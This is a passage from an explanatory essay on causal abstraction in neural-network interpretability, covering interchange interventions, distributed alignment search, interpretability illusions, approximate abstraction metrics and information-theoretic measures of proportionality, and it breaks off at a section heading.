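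One plausible-looking case comes from Llama 3.1 8B, which adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy. A natural algorithm for this has a variable that records whether to carry the one. The sum 27 + 64 involves a carry and 18 + 11 does not, so transplanting the variable's value from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations could not align this variable, but a slightly more flexible map that also stretches or skews two of the rotated coordinates could.

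But when the researchers deleted those two coordinates, the model was still 98.8% accurate, compared with 99.1% when they deleted two at random. Models can sometimes compensate for a deletion, so this isn't conclusive. However, the researchers could also use the carry direction to change answers by amounts other than 10, which has nothing to do with carrying.

They suggest recognising such cases by looking at the model's ordinary activations. For a genuine feature, such as whether a sentence's subject is singular, the ordinary activations for singular subjects already lie in the region that produces singular verbs. For a parasite feature, the ordinary activations separate along one direction, the outputs change along another, and only the map connects the two.

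Tighter limits on the mapping help to some extent. Rotations failed on the carry variable, though Sutter and colleagues prove that rotations can also find parasite features under stricter conditions. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* uses linear maps that cannot magnify activations. This limit would exclude maps that work by amplifying a small difference, which the map in the parasite proof may need to do, but it would not exclude a rotation that finds parasite features.

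### Testing the map on new inputs

Another reply is to require the map to work on inputs unlike those used to train it, on the grounds that an explanation should generalise. In the main Pythia experiment, the test sentences were new but reused names from training. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, even a complex map failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, the non-linear map still had an IIA of 100% and the linear map did reasonably well. The map for the untrained model had apparently depended on particular names.

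This is good evidence that new inputs can expose a map that has memorised its examples, but it is less useful for choosing between algorithms. The experiment with P, Q and R already used new test inputs, because its inputs were random lists of numbers, and both algorithms still passed. A map can learn a general rule for converting one algorithm's variables into another's, and that rule may work on every input. The circuit with the unused D₁ is an extreme case, because its map has only one rule, "check whether D₁ equals D₂", which never fails.

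### Accepting that implementation is cheap

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and keep their weak requirement for implementation. They argue that even a contrived map gives real control over the network. Someone with the map can set each of the algorithm's variables separately and get the predicted answer, which is all an interventionist theory of causation requires. They would therefore rely on a theory of explanation to exclude such maps.

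This is a problem for the view that perfect fidelity makes an explanation proportionate. The best case for that view rests on Woodward's interventionism, which by this argument does not restrict the map. The rival algorithm that compares A₁ with A₃ would then be as proportionate as the circuit with B₁ and B₂, even for a network that never makes the rival's comparisons. A defender could require the network to use the variables in its ordinary runs, which would exclude D₁ and probably the carry variable. But IIA does not measure how the network produces its answers when nobody is intervening.

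## How the choice of interventions decides whether a coarse variable counts as faithful

IIA is an average over a distribution of interventions, which someone has to choose. Even with a fixed alignment map, an algorithm's IIA depends on this choice, so the same coarse variable can pass or fail.

### One odd state in ten

Suppose one value of an algorithm's variable covers ten states of a network. The network outputs 1 from nine of them and 0 from the tenth. The algorithm must make the same prediction for all ten, so its best option is 1. How faithful is the algorithm to the network?

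- If we put the network into each state equally often, fidelity is 90%.
- If we take the states from ordinary runs, and the odd one occurs once in a thousand runs, fidelity is 99.9%.
- If every state has to agree with the prediction, the algorithm fails.

The coarse value has no determinate effect, whatever the weights. We could fix this by giving the odd state its own value, which would raise the score by ten points under the first way of counting and by a tenth of a point under the second. Woodward is counting in the second way when he allows "almost" irrelevance, with rare exceptions.

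A rare exception is also easy to miss. A researcher who samples 1,000 ordinary runs with this value has a 37% chance of never seeing the odd state, in which case she would report 100%.

Asiaee shows how large the effect of the distribution can be in a trained network that classifies handwritten digits and has a hidden layer of 512 units. The algorithms were smaller versions of the network that kept 256 units in that layer. Each test took two images and swapped the value of each kept unit between them with a fixed probability.

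| How the smaller network was made | Fidelity, swapping 10% of units | Fidelity, swapping 50% of units |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the units that vary most | 99.0% | 68.9% |
| Merging units | 98.4% | 55.9% |
| Keeping units at random | 95.4% | 52.1% |

The smaller networks are the same in both columns. The drop could mean that these networks are poor explanations. It could also mean that the test is too far from normal operation, because swapping half the units evenly mixes two images' activations, and probably no single image would produce that mixture.

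### States that no input produces

Geiger and colleagues partly avoid this problem because their alignment map covers only activations that some input produces. This is why the state (1, 1) did not count against the pair-matching circuit. If no input produced the odd state in the ten-state example, the test would exclude it and fidelity would be 100%. The restriction is reasonable if we want to know how a network reaches its answers, since no input puts the network in the excluded states.

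However, the restriction applies to one cell at a time, so a swap can still combine source and base activations that no single input produces together. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that this is hard to avoid. Suppose a network's natural states fill a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin. If we combine the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1), we get (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it is √2 from the origin.

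If we try every pair of states, some swap will leave the natural region unless the coordinates we swap vary independently, so that the region is a rectangle, or its equivalent in more dimensions, with sides parallel to those coordinates. The cells for B₁ and B₂ vary independently because each pair of inputs can be in any of its states whatever state the other pair is in. Trained networks rarely meet this condition. Grant and colleagues compared natural and altered states for three common methods, including DAS, and the two differed in every case.

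### Two inputs that are always equal

Excluding unnatural combinations altogether lets some false explanations pass every test. Suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are always both 0 or both 1. A middle unit copies x₁, and the output copies the middle unit, so nothing depends on x₂. An explanation in which the middle unit copies x₂ would still pass every test, because the two inputs never differ.

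The proposed algorithm is a chain in which Y₂ copies Y₁ and Y₃ copies Y₂. We correctly align Y₂ with the middle unit and Y₃ with the output, but we align Y₁ with x₂. The explanation therefore names the wrong input as the cause. If both inputs are 0 and we set the middle unit to 1, the network outputs 1, as the algorithm predicts. The network's output also matches the algorithm's prediction in the other tests, so IIA is 100%.

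The mistake appears when the inputs can differ. With inputs 1 and 0, the network outputs 1 but the algorithm predicts 0. If all four combinations of inputs are equally likely, swaps on Y₂ agree with the algorithm only half the time.

One response is that every causal claim about a network has this weakness. For any network and any finite list of inputs, we can build a second network that behaves the same on the listed inputs but gives a different answer on every other input. No test that uses only the listed inputs can distinguish the two networks. So we always need some assumption about the inputs, and here we could add the condition "x₁ = x₂" to the explanation.

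The condition makes all the predictions correct, but x₂ still doesn't cause the output, so the explanation is wrong about which input the network uses. Trained networks often rely on mechanisms that work for typical inputs and fail on contrived ones, so useful explanations may have to be limited to typical inputs. A limited explanation can still identify the right mechanism within its limits, but this one identifies the wrong mechanism even there.

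We can find the right input by changing x₁ and x₂ separately, since only changing x₁ affects the output. Either change puts the network into a state that none of its usual inputs produce. The same problem arises with Sophie if her trainers use only scarlet and cyan targets, the two values of Franklin-Hall's variable. "Red", "scarlet" and "not cyan" then fit her behaviour equally well, and we have to show her a crimson target and a green one to find out which is right.

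### Activating a dormant unit

Unnatural states can also support a false explanation. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that copies its input x. Its three hidden units, h₁, h₂ and h₃, have activations (x, 0, x), and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. The first unit is *disconnected* because the output does not depend on it. The second is *dormant* because it is 0 on every input, although changing it would change the output. The input therefore reaches the output only through h₃.

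If we now swap along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂, with 1 as the base input and 5 as the source, the hidden layer changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Swapping h₃ would give the same output, but here h₃ has not changed. Instead, the swap has activated h₂ using the variation in h₁, which normally has no effect on the output. An algorithm that stores x in this direction would have an IIA of 100%.

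Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. In sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi's mango, the model has to name the recipient, which it works out from the position of the repeated name. They used DAS to search for a direction that carries this position, first in one of the model's MLP layers (blocks of units that process each word separately) and then in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its results. Earlier research had found that the MLP layer contributed little to the task.

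They measured how far each swap moved the model from the right name towards the wrong one, with 100% meaning no preference on average.

| What they swapped | Shift towards the wrong name | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
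| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The direction in the MLP layer had an effect that the whole layer lacked, and most of that effect disappeared after removing the component that the rest of the model cannot read. The direction in the residual stream kept nearly all of its effect without such a component, so the paper treats it as genuine.

### Illusion or discovery?

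Makelov and colleagues called the first result an "interpretability illusion". The developers of DAS rejected the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They regard such directions as real features of how a network's representations are arranged.

They also note that the MLP direction changed only 4.2% of answers, in a model that gets over 90% right. They would consider this a failure to find anything, since their own studies often have an IIA of around 85%. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components often contribute to the same task. A component that reliably moves the model halfway to another answer could therefore matter even if it rarely changes the answer by itself.

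Wu and colleagues' main technical objection is that removing the disconnected part of a genuine direction can make it look illusory. In the copying network, removing this part from h₃ leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a swap along this vector changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5. But they leave the vector at its reduced length. If we rescale it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues do, the output is 5. The illusory direction also gives 5 when we treat it the same way, because a network with one output has only one direction left once we remove everything disconnected. So we can't use this toy network to tell whether the test works.

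Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is partly artificial in this network, because rotating the hidden layer can make the illusory direction play the role of h₃. They think the distinction is more meaningful in a real model, where such a rotation would have to mix different components.

Wu and colleagues have a stronger argument about a second experiment, on factual recall. Each direction was trained on a single pair of facts, so it could learn to return the source's answer without representing anything more general. Testing the direction on other facts would probably reveal this.

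The two sides partly defend different claims. Wu and colleagues write that an IIA of 100% makes an algorithm a faithful explanation "under the set of interventions we perform". The illusory direction in the copying network is faithful in this sense, because swapping along it controls the output. But it gives a false account of how the network copies x when nobody intervenes, because h₂ then stays at 0.

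### Right answers by the wrong route

Grant and colleagues call an unnatural state *harmless* if what is unnatural about it has no effect on later layers, and *pernicious* if it activates a pathway that natural inputs never use. They stress that whether a state is harmless or pernicious depends on the claim being made. In one of their examples, a small circuit sorts four states into two classes, A and B. Adding the average difference between the classes to either B state makes the circuit output "A", so the intervention has a 100% success rate. But for one of the two B states, it works by activating a unit that is inactive on all four natural states.

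They reduced the problem by adding a penalty to DAS that pulls altered states towards natural ones with the same variable values. On artificial data, the penalty alone cut the average distance between altered and natural states from 0.032 to 0.007 while IIA stayed above 99%, and the alignments transferred better to new classes. They warn that being close to natural states does not guarantee that the network uses its natural pathways.

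*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) confirmed that an intervention's distance from natural states is a poor guide to whether it is misleading. The researchers planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every ordinary test prompt, so the researchers could switch them off to see which successful interventions had depended on them. They then tried to identify those interventions by distance. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two standard distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46, where guessing scores 0.5. The misleading interventions were, if anything, closer to natural states than the others.

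Their own test restricts each unit in later layers to the range it has in natural runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the model's preference disappears. Scores were between 0.82 and 1.00 when the planted pathways pushed individual units out of their normal range. On the three larger models, they were 0.39 to 0.70 when every unit stayed in range and only the combination of values was unnatural.

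When the planted pathways were present during training and pushed units out of range, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes on the same task relied mainly on them. But in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on out-of-range activity. That share was about 30% for verb agreement in Qwen2.5-7B when Liu and Chen prevented DAS from using the directions that normally carry the answer. So the problem may be uncommon in ordinary use, although these figures exclude the in-range pathways that the test often misses.

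An easier check is to compare the effect of swapping along a learned direction with the effect of swapping the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that the effects of perpendicular parts approximately add up to the effect of the whole, so a part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. Suppose the source input changes a state by (1, 0), and the output is the sum of the two coordinates. Swapping the whole state raises the output by 1. Swapping along a direction 22.5° from the first axis raises it by 1.207, because this also changes the second coordinate, which the source input does not change.

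DAS tends to choose such directions because its usual training objective rewards larger effects. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested 14 models and removed most of the excess effect by training DAS to match the effect of swapping the whole state instead. Their comparison would flag the direction in GPT-2's MLP layer, because swapping the whole layer moved the answer the wrong way. It would miss the illusory direction in the copying network, where swapping the whole hidden layer also gives 5.

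### What the guarantees cover

In Asiaee's main proposal, *certified interventional fidelity*, a researcher states which inputs and interventions her claim is about and how much weight each gets. The method then puts a lower limit on fidelity over that distribution, at a confidence level such as 95%. This doesn't guarantee that the mechanism is correct. She can check the results as often as she likes and stop whenever they are good enough. She can also concentrate on suspected failures, provided she reweights the results to match the distribution she stated.

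When each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, 64 tests were enough to certify a fidelity of at least 90% for one of the digit networks above. When the chance was 50%, none of the smaller networks could be certified at that level. Asiaee states that the method solves an estimation problem and does not establish whether an algorithm captures the right causal structure. In the puzzle about equal inputs, the method would certify the wrong algorithm.

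Joshi and colleagues address this second problem. Suppose a researcher finds that changing some activations makes a chatbot refuse more requests. They accept that intervening there changes refusals under the tested conditions, but they think the researcher needs further assumptions, including about what stays the same on new inputs, to conclude that this is *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will persist when users invent new ways around the model's safeguards.

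Some methods are guaranteed to recover separate variables, but only if the data vary enough. If the sentiment of a text always changes with its topic, for example, these methods cannot separate the two, just as ordinary inputs could not separate x₁ from x₂. Joshi and colleagues therefore offer a way to work out which guarantee a claim needs, but they give no general guarantee that it will hold.

Other researchers look for the worst case. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) examines three published *circuits*, subsets of a model's components that supposedly explain a task, and searches for the inputs on which each circuit's output differs most from the full model's. Such a search can refute the claim that a circuit always works, but failing to find a counterexample does not prove the claim.

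In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) prove such claims for image classifiers. One guarantee is that a circuit's output stays within a fixed distance of the full network's for every input in a continuous region, such as all slightly altered versions of a given image. Another fixes the circuit's input and covers every state the rest of the network could be in on inputs from such a region. This is the "every state must agree" standard, limited to states that real inputs can produce. Circuits chosen by sampling often failed this standard, sometimes after tiny changes. The guarantees hold only within the stated regions, and the networks are much smaller than modern language models.

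### Which interventions suit which claim

For a claim about typical behaviour, the test should use the inputs the network will meet, in realistic proportions. The ten-state value is then 99.9% faithful, and for most purposes the odd state does not need a separate value. If x₁ and x₂ will always be equal, it does not matter much that they cannot be told apart.

For a worst-case claim, it shouldn't matter how often the odd state occurs. Someone who can choose the network's inputs can produce that state every time, and the coarse value will be wrong every time. The researcher should either split the coarse value or exclude the odd state from her claim. She also has to specify the range of states her claim covers, because a failure outside that range does not refute it.

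To test a claim about mechanism, researchers need interventions that distinguish rival explanations, even if those interventions rarely or never occur in practice. Changing x₂ without x₁ has zero probability under the ordinary distribution, yet it shows which input the network uses. For a coarse variable, the most informative swaps exchange different realisations of the same value. If a swap creates an unnatural state, researchers also need evidence that the network reached its answer through pathways it normally uses. IIA does not provide that evidence under any distribution.

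## How much fidelity a coarser variable may cost

An algorithm simple enough to understand rarely matches a trained network exactly. Most are *approximate abstractions*, which match the network on most interventions or to within some error. An exact abstraction can merge two values only when they have the same effect, but an approximate one can also merge values with similar effects, so we have to decide how similar they must be.

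### Where to take the maximum

Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, start from the two routes that must end in the same state if an abstraction is exact. Their distance measures how far apart the two end states are:

d(L, H) = min over κ of max over i and u of dist( τ(L(u, i)), H(κ(u), ω(i)) )

Here i is an intervention and u is a *context*, which fixes everything that comes from outside the model, such as a network's inputs. The function κ translates low-level contexts into high-level ones, and the minimum selects the most favourable κ. The rest of the formula takes the worst case over interventions and contexts, so one bad combination determines the distance. The distance is 0 exactly when H is an exact abstraction of L.

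If contexts have probabilities, there are less severe versions. IIA is in the last row for comparison.

| Version | Over contexts | Over interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Maximum | Maximum |
| Expected error | Average | Maximum |
| Chance of a large error | Probability that the error is at least β | Maximum |
| With an intervention distribution | Average | Average over the low-level ways of making each high-level intervention, then maximum over high-level interventions |
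| IIA | Average | Average |

Beckers and colleagues use the example of heating a room to 70°F to motivate the version with an intervention distribution. Superheating one corner and freezing the rest could achieve this, but no ordinary heater works that way, so this case should have little weight. The same reasoning applies to the coarse value with one odd state in ten. Its error is 1 in the first three versions, because the maximum error occurs at the odd state, but with an intervention distribution the error is the probability of that state.

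The user also chooses "dist", the distance between two states. For example, if a model predicts both gender and height, a researcher interested only in height can give errors about gender zero weight.

Some errors come from the choice of variables, and no change to the algorithm's mechanisms will remove them. Suppose X₁ causes X₂ and X₂ causes X₃, and someone merges X₁ and X₃ into one variable. Changing the merged variable can then change X₂, and changing X₂ changes the merged variable, so no algorithm without loops can be exact. But Beckers and colleagues prove that if the alignment works cell by cell, we can always make the abstraction exact by changing the *low-level* model's mechanisms, so an imperfect algorithm exactly describes some other network with the same units.

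In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues use a more general measure that includes IIA as a special case. It has three adjustable parts: a function that compares two high-level states, an intervention distribution, and a statistic that turns the comparisons into one number. A researcher can set a cutoff for what counts as an approximate abstraction. Geiger and colleagues want faithfulness to be a matter of degree, and they think the right metric depends on the situation. For safety reasons, we might need a perfectly faithful explanation on some inputs and care less about the others.

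One of their examples pairs a model that adds whole numbers with a coarser model that adds only multiples of 10. If we round down, 27 + 64 becomes 20 + 60, and the coarse model gives 80. The true sum is 91, which rounds down to 90. The coarse model is wrong by 10 whenever the last digits add up to 10 or more, which happens 45% of the time if all digits are equally likely. The average error is therefore 4.5, the largest error is 10, and a score that counts exact matches, such as IIA, would be 55%. An error of 10 hardly matters if the sums are in the thousands, but it does if they are below 50.

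### Consistency and information loss

A low error can also mean that an abstraction has almost no content. Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2023), in *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning*, note that a model with one variable that can take only one value is consistent with any model. They therefore distinguish two kinds of error.

- *Interventional consistency* compares the two routes at the high level, as above. Details that the coarse variables leave out do not count as errors.
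- *Interventional information loss* translates the coarse model's result back down and compares it with the detailed model's own result. A coarse value usually covers several detailed states, so the translation spreads its probability evenly over them. Missing details can now count as errors.

Two further measures start from an intervention on the coarse model and compare the results at the high level or the low level. The information loss is always at least as large as the other three errors, so it is the strictest test.

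Zennaro and colleagues tried these measures on a twelve-variable toy model of lung cancer. They wanted a coarse model with two variables, smoking and health, where health replaces coughing and fatigue. A patient can have both symptoms, neither, only a cough or only fatigue. They searched every way of sorting these four cases into two health values, together with three candidate mechanisms.

The lowest consistency error was 0.029, for a health variable that groups patients who have both symptoms with patients who have neither. This is the pair-matching circuit's "same or different" variable, applied to symptoms. The lowest information loss was 0.160, for a variable that separates patients with both symptoms from everyone else.

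They then used each abstraction for two tasks. The first was to predict the health variable, as a clinic might when deciding who needs further examination. The second was to infer coughing and fatigue from health, then use these to predict car accidents. The table shows how far the coarse model's probabilities differ from the detailed model's, in percentage points.

| Prediction | Abstraction with the best consistency | Abstraction with the least information loss |
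|---|---|---|
| Health, without smoking | 0.7 | 8.5 |
| Health, with smoking | 0.0 | 11.8 |
| Car accidents, without smoking | 42.3 | 25.2 |
| Car accidents, with smoking | 42.5 | 8.6 |

Each abstraction did better on the task that resembled its measure. The most consistent one predicted its own health variable almost perfectly, but that variable is a poor predictor of anything that depends on whether a patient is tired.

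The result fits Woodward's point that we can assess proportionality only after fixing the effect. Under consistency, the search could select the effect as well as the cause, and it selected an effect that was easy to predict, whereas information loss kept the effect fixed at full detail. Choosing the effect is less of a problem for a network's final answer, which researchers usually fix in advance, but they still have to choose the intermediate variables.

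Which abstraction scored best also depended on the interventions tested. In a second experiment, the researchers wanted to predict lung cancer after changes to a patient's environment. When they tested only those changes, the best-scoring abstraction's predictions were wrong by 11 to 18 percentage points. When they also tested interventions on genes, a different abstraction scored best, and its predictions were wrong by 22 to 28 points.

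### A price for each value

Suppose the pigeon Sophie always pecks at scarlet targets, pecks at crimson ones with probability 0.9, and never pecks at blue ones. She sees the three colours equally often. "Red" no longer has a determinate effect, because scarlet and crimson have slightly different effects on her pecking. Fang and Zhang's definition of proportionality therefore requires a separate value for each colour, although most people would probably still say that she pecks at red things.

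Merging scarlet and crimson loses little fidelity. If we predict their mean, 0.95, we are wrong by 0.05 for each of them and exactly right for blue, so the average error is (0.05 + 0.05 + 0)/3 = 0.033. Merging all three colours loses much more, because the mean is then 0.633 and the errors are 0.367, 0.267 and 0.633, which average 0.422.

To choose between these options, we need to know how much error, p, is worth accepting to have one value fewer. We then add p to each option's error once for each value it has.

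| Values kept | Average error | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Scarlet, crimson, blue | 0 | 3p |
| Red, blue | 0.033 | 0.033 + 2p |
| One value for all three | 0.422 | 0.422 + p |

The two-valued variable "red or blue" beats both the three-valued and the one-valued variable when p is between 0.033 and 0.389. This range is wide enough that two people could set p a factor of ten apart and still choose the same variable. In such cases, it doesn't matter much that nobody knows the exact value of p.

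In other cases, a small disagreement about the penalty for each value could decide whether we keep full detail or none. Suppose Sophie pecked at half of the crimson targets. Merging crimson with scarlet would then lower fidelity by 0.167, and merging all three colours would lower it by 0.333. We should keep all three values if the penalty is below 0.167 and merge them all if it is above, so two values would never be the single best choice.

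The answer also depends on how we measure error. In the original example, the maximum error is 0.05 after the first merge and 0.633 after the second, so if we use the maximum instead of the average, two values are best when the penalty per value is between 0.05 and 0.583. If we ignore errors below 0.1, the first merge adds no error. The average error depends on how often Sophie sees each colour, as it did for the odd state in ten.

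The data therefore give us a curve of the smallest error we can achieve with each number of values, but they don't determine how much extra error we should accept to use fewer values. *The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions* (2024) describes a method for learning variables that makes a similar trade-off, between compressing a cause and keeping the information needed to predict the effects of interventions. The paper leaves the fine-tuning of this trade-off to future work, along with an extension of the method to proportionality.

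Kinney's measure of a variable's value to a decision-maker could help set a limit on how much fidelity can be lost by using a coarser variable, but the limit would be different for the doctor and the regulator. Another option is to base the limit on the length of the code needed to write the explanation down. Woodward's allowance for "almost" irrelevant details doesn't settle the matter, because he sets no threshold for how much a detail may matter.

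### Different algorithms for different inputs

Another response to imperfect fidelity is to use more than one algorithm. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, ask what we should conclude if 70% of swaps succeed. The algorithm might be mostly right or completely misleading about the network, and the average doesn't show which. For example, suppose an algorithm is right about every swap between two inputs from a particular 84% of the inputs, and wrong about every other swap. Its IIA is 0.84², or about 70%. An algorithm that fails on 30% of swaps, spread evenly over all the inputs, has about the same IIA.

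In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 small to add three numbers, X, Y and Z, each from 1 to 10, which gives 1,000 possible inputs. Each candidate algorithm has one middle variable, which holds one of the numbers, the sum of two, or the sum of all three. Using distributed alignment search (DAS), they found the separate numbers in the layers up to the fourth, and only the complete sum in layer 11. In the layers between, the algorithms for separate numbers and partial sums all fitted imperfectly.

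The algorithm whose middle variable is the complete sum had an IIA of 100% in every layer. Pîslar and colleagues call it the *trivial model* because it doesn't specify how the network reaches the sum. Its middle variable is like the variable that represents a whole hidden layer and has the network's answers as its values.

Their solution is a *combined model*, which uses different algorithms for different inputs:

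1. For each non-trivial algorithm, try a swap in both directions between every pair of inputs, and record how many of the two succeed.
2. Choose a required level of fidelity, such as 100%. For each algorithm, add inputs to a group one at a time, starting with those that have the most successful swaps, for as long as the group's average stays at the required level.
3. Assign the largest group to its algorithm, remove those inputs, and repeat with the rest.
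4. Give any inputs left over to the trivial model.

The *strength* of the combined model is the share of inputs it assigns to models other than the trivial one. An earlier paper, *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), looked for the largest set of inputs on which a single algorithm worked perfectly. The new method allows some failures and several algorithms.

In layer 7 of the addition network, combined models were stronger than single algorithms when the required fidelity was between 90% and 100%, but had no advantage at 80%.

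The second task was to evaluate logical formulas such as "not (not X and Y)". There are 64 inputs, because X and Y can each be true or false, the connective can be "and" or "or", and each of three negations can be present or absent. At layer 10 and 100% fidelity, no single algorithm the researchers compared covered more than half of the inputs. Combining an algorithm that tracks the negation in front of X with one that tracks the value of X after that negation raised coverage to 75%. Combining the first algorithm instead with one that tracks the value of X after both that negation and the outer one raised coverage to 88%. At 80% fidelity, each algorithm covered all 64 inputs on its own.

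### The right grain or extra complexity?

A combined model could be the right description if the network treats some inputs differently from others. By layer 7, for example, it may have added X and Y on some inputs but not on others. Any single algorithm would then be wrong about some inputs, whichever variable we chose, and using a separate algorithm for each group would describe a real difference in how the network handles them.

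But the scores are only weak evidence for this. The method uses the same swaps to choose the groups and to measure their fidelity, so a group with 100% fidelity may just be a collection of inputs whose swaps succeeded. The method also uses the complete set of inputs to form the groups, which leaves no new inputs for testing them.

The score covers only swaps between inputs in the same group. If the base input belongs to the group for X + Y and the source belongs to the group for Z, the source run has no value for X + Y to transplant. Suppose two algorithms covered 32 and 16 of the 64 logic inputs, for a strength of 75%. Only 1,232 of the 4,032 possible swaps between different inputs, or about 31%, would count towards the score.

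Strength doesn't measure the extra complexity either, since it doesn't decrease when we add another algorithm or need a longer rule to sort the inputs. At the extreme, we could put each input in its own group. No swaps with other inputs would then be possible, so any algorithm that gets the answer right would pass. Strength favours explanations with some internal structure, but it doesn't favour coarser variables or measure whether the amount of structure is right. An input counts equally whether its algorithm has a variable for X alone or for X + Y.

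A researcher could test whether the groups are real by looking for a short rule that predicts them in half of the inputs, then trying it on the other half. Pîslar and colleagues illustrate combined models with an imagined network that follows such a rule. It adds X and Y first when X is at most 3, adds Y and Z first when X is from 4 to 6, and adds all three numbers at once when X is larger. If a rule worked on the second half, it would be good evidence that the network switches between methods. If the inputs could only be sorted by listing them, the combined model would resemble M\*, the circuit with a special exception for the pair 7, 1, but with up to 1,000 entries instead of one exception. The combined model could have the same fidelity and strength in both cases.

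## Measuring surplus detail in bits

A fixed penalty per value weights every value equally, although a rarely used distinction adds less detail than a common one. The bit, from information theory, is a finer unit. Philosophers of biology have used it to compare causes, and some have proposed measures of proportionality.

### How specific is a cause?

The *entropy* H of a variable measures uncertainty about its value in bits. A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy, and two fair coins have 2. The *mutual information* I of two variables is the number of bits by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other.

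Griffiths and colleagues, in *Measuring Causal Specificity* (2015), wanted to compare DNA with the polymerase, the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA. Both affect which RNA a cell makes, but DNA seems to be the more specific cause. They measured the specificity of a cause C for an effect E as

I(E; do(C)) = H(E) − H(E | do(C))

where do(C) means that an experimenter sets C. Setting C cuts it off from its own causes, so a common cause of C and E cannot add to the score. Suppose there are four equally likely DNA sequences, each with its own RNA, and the polymerase works half the time. DNA and the polymerase then each share 1 bit with the RNA. With sixteen sequences, DNA shares 2 bits and the polymerase still shares only 1.

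Bourrat (2018), in *Variation of information as a measure of one-to-one causal specificity*, describes a difference that this measure misses. One strain of bacteria has four variants of a gene, two of which make it resistant to an antibiotic. Another strain has only two variants, one resistant and one not. If the variants in each strain are equally likely, the gene shares 1 bit with resistance in both strains. But four variants have 2 bits of entropy, so in the first strain 1 bit makes no difference to resistance. Bourrat proposes a measure that counts this bit:

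VI = H(E | do(C)) + H(do(C) | E)

The term H(E | do(C)) is *missing* information, what we still don't know about the effect after setting the cause. The term H(do(C) | E) is *surplus* information, how much the cause can still vary once we know the effect. VI is 1 bit for the strain with four variants and 0 for the other.

Gebharter and Eronen (2023), in *Quantifying Proportionality and the Limits of Higher-Level Causation and Explanation*, match these terms to the two requirements in Woodward's 2010 version of proportionality, which he later replaced with (P*). They measure proportionality as

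PROP = I(E; do(C)) / H(E, C)

The denominator is the sum of the shared, missing and surplus bits. PROP is 1 if each value of the cause goes with exactly one value of the effect and vice versa, and 0 if the cause and effect share no information.

*Comparing Causes* (Pocheville, Griffiths and Stotz, 2017) makes an earlier proposal, which later writers interpret in different ways. According to Bourrat, the rule is to merge values so that entropy is as low as possible and mutual information as high as possible. *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality* presents the measure as mutual information alone. The two versions give different results for a lightbulb that could be controlled by either a switch or a dial with ten positions, five for "on" and five for "off". Each control has 1 bit of mutual information with the bulb. If the dial's positions are equally likely, it has 3.32 bits of entropy,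 so 2.32 are surplus. Mutual information alone ranks the two controls equally, as Woodward's permissive reading does, but the rule Bourrat describes selects the switch.

Bourrat has a reservation about applying this rule to one case at a time. The rule would merge the four gene variants into two, but a biologist who edits DNA produces a particular variant. To compare many strains, she needs the same kind of intervention in each, and in some strains the merged variants would have different effects. Bourrat would therefore keep all four. Someone comparing several networks could have the same reason to keep the three-valued B₁, if the direction of the difference affected the answer in some of them.

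### One pair variable

We can apply these measures to the pair-matching network by holding the second pair at "same" and giving the first pair random binary inputs. The network then outputs "match" half the time, so its output has 1 bit of entropy.

| Variable for the first pair | Entropy | Shared with the answer | Missing | Surplus | PROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "First larger" or not | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
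| "Same" or "different" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| "Same", "first larger" or "second larger" | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Both inputs in full | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The three-valued variable has half a bit of surplus because the answer is "no match" half the time, and the variable then holds one more bit, which tells us which input is larger. "First larger or not" has the same surplus, but it also has missing information because it gives "second larger" and "same" the same value. IIA detects only the missing information. It was 75% for "first larger or not" and 100% for the other three variables.

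The surplus depends on how often each value occurs. If the three values are equally likely, the variable has 1.58 bits of entropy and shares 0.92 bits with the answer, so the surplus is 0.67 bits. Philosophers of biology disagree about how to weight the values. Equal weights suit questions about what a cause could do, and actual frequencies suit questions about what it does in a given population. *Causal Entropy and Information Gain for Measuring Causal Control* (2023) defines the measures for any weights, so a researcher can use the same intervention distribution for surplus as for IIA.

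Mutual information alone never penalises a refinement, because the finer value determines the coarser one, provided the weights of the finer values add up to the weight of the value they replace. Going from two equally likely values to three equally likely values lowers the shared information from 1 bit to 0.92 bits, but only because "different" now occurs two thirds of the time, so the answer is more predictable to begin with. With consistent weights, splitting "different" leaves the shared information at 1 bit and adds to the surplus.

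### An exchange rate between lost and surplus bits

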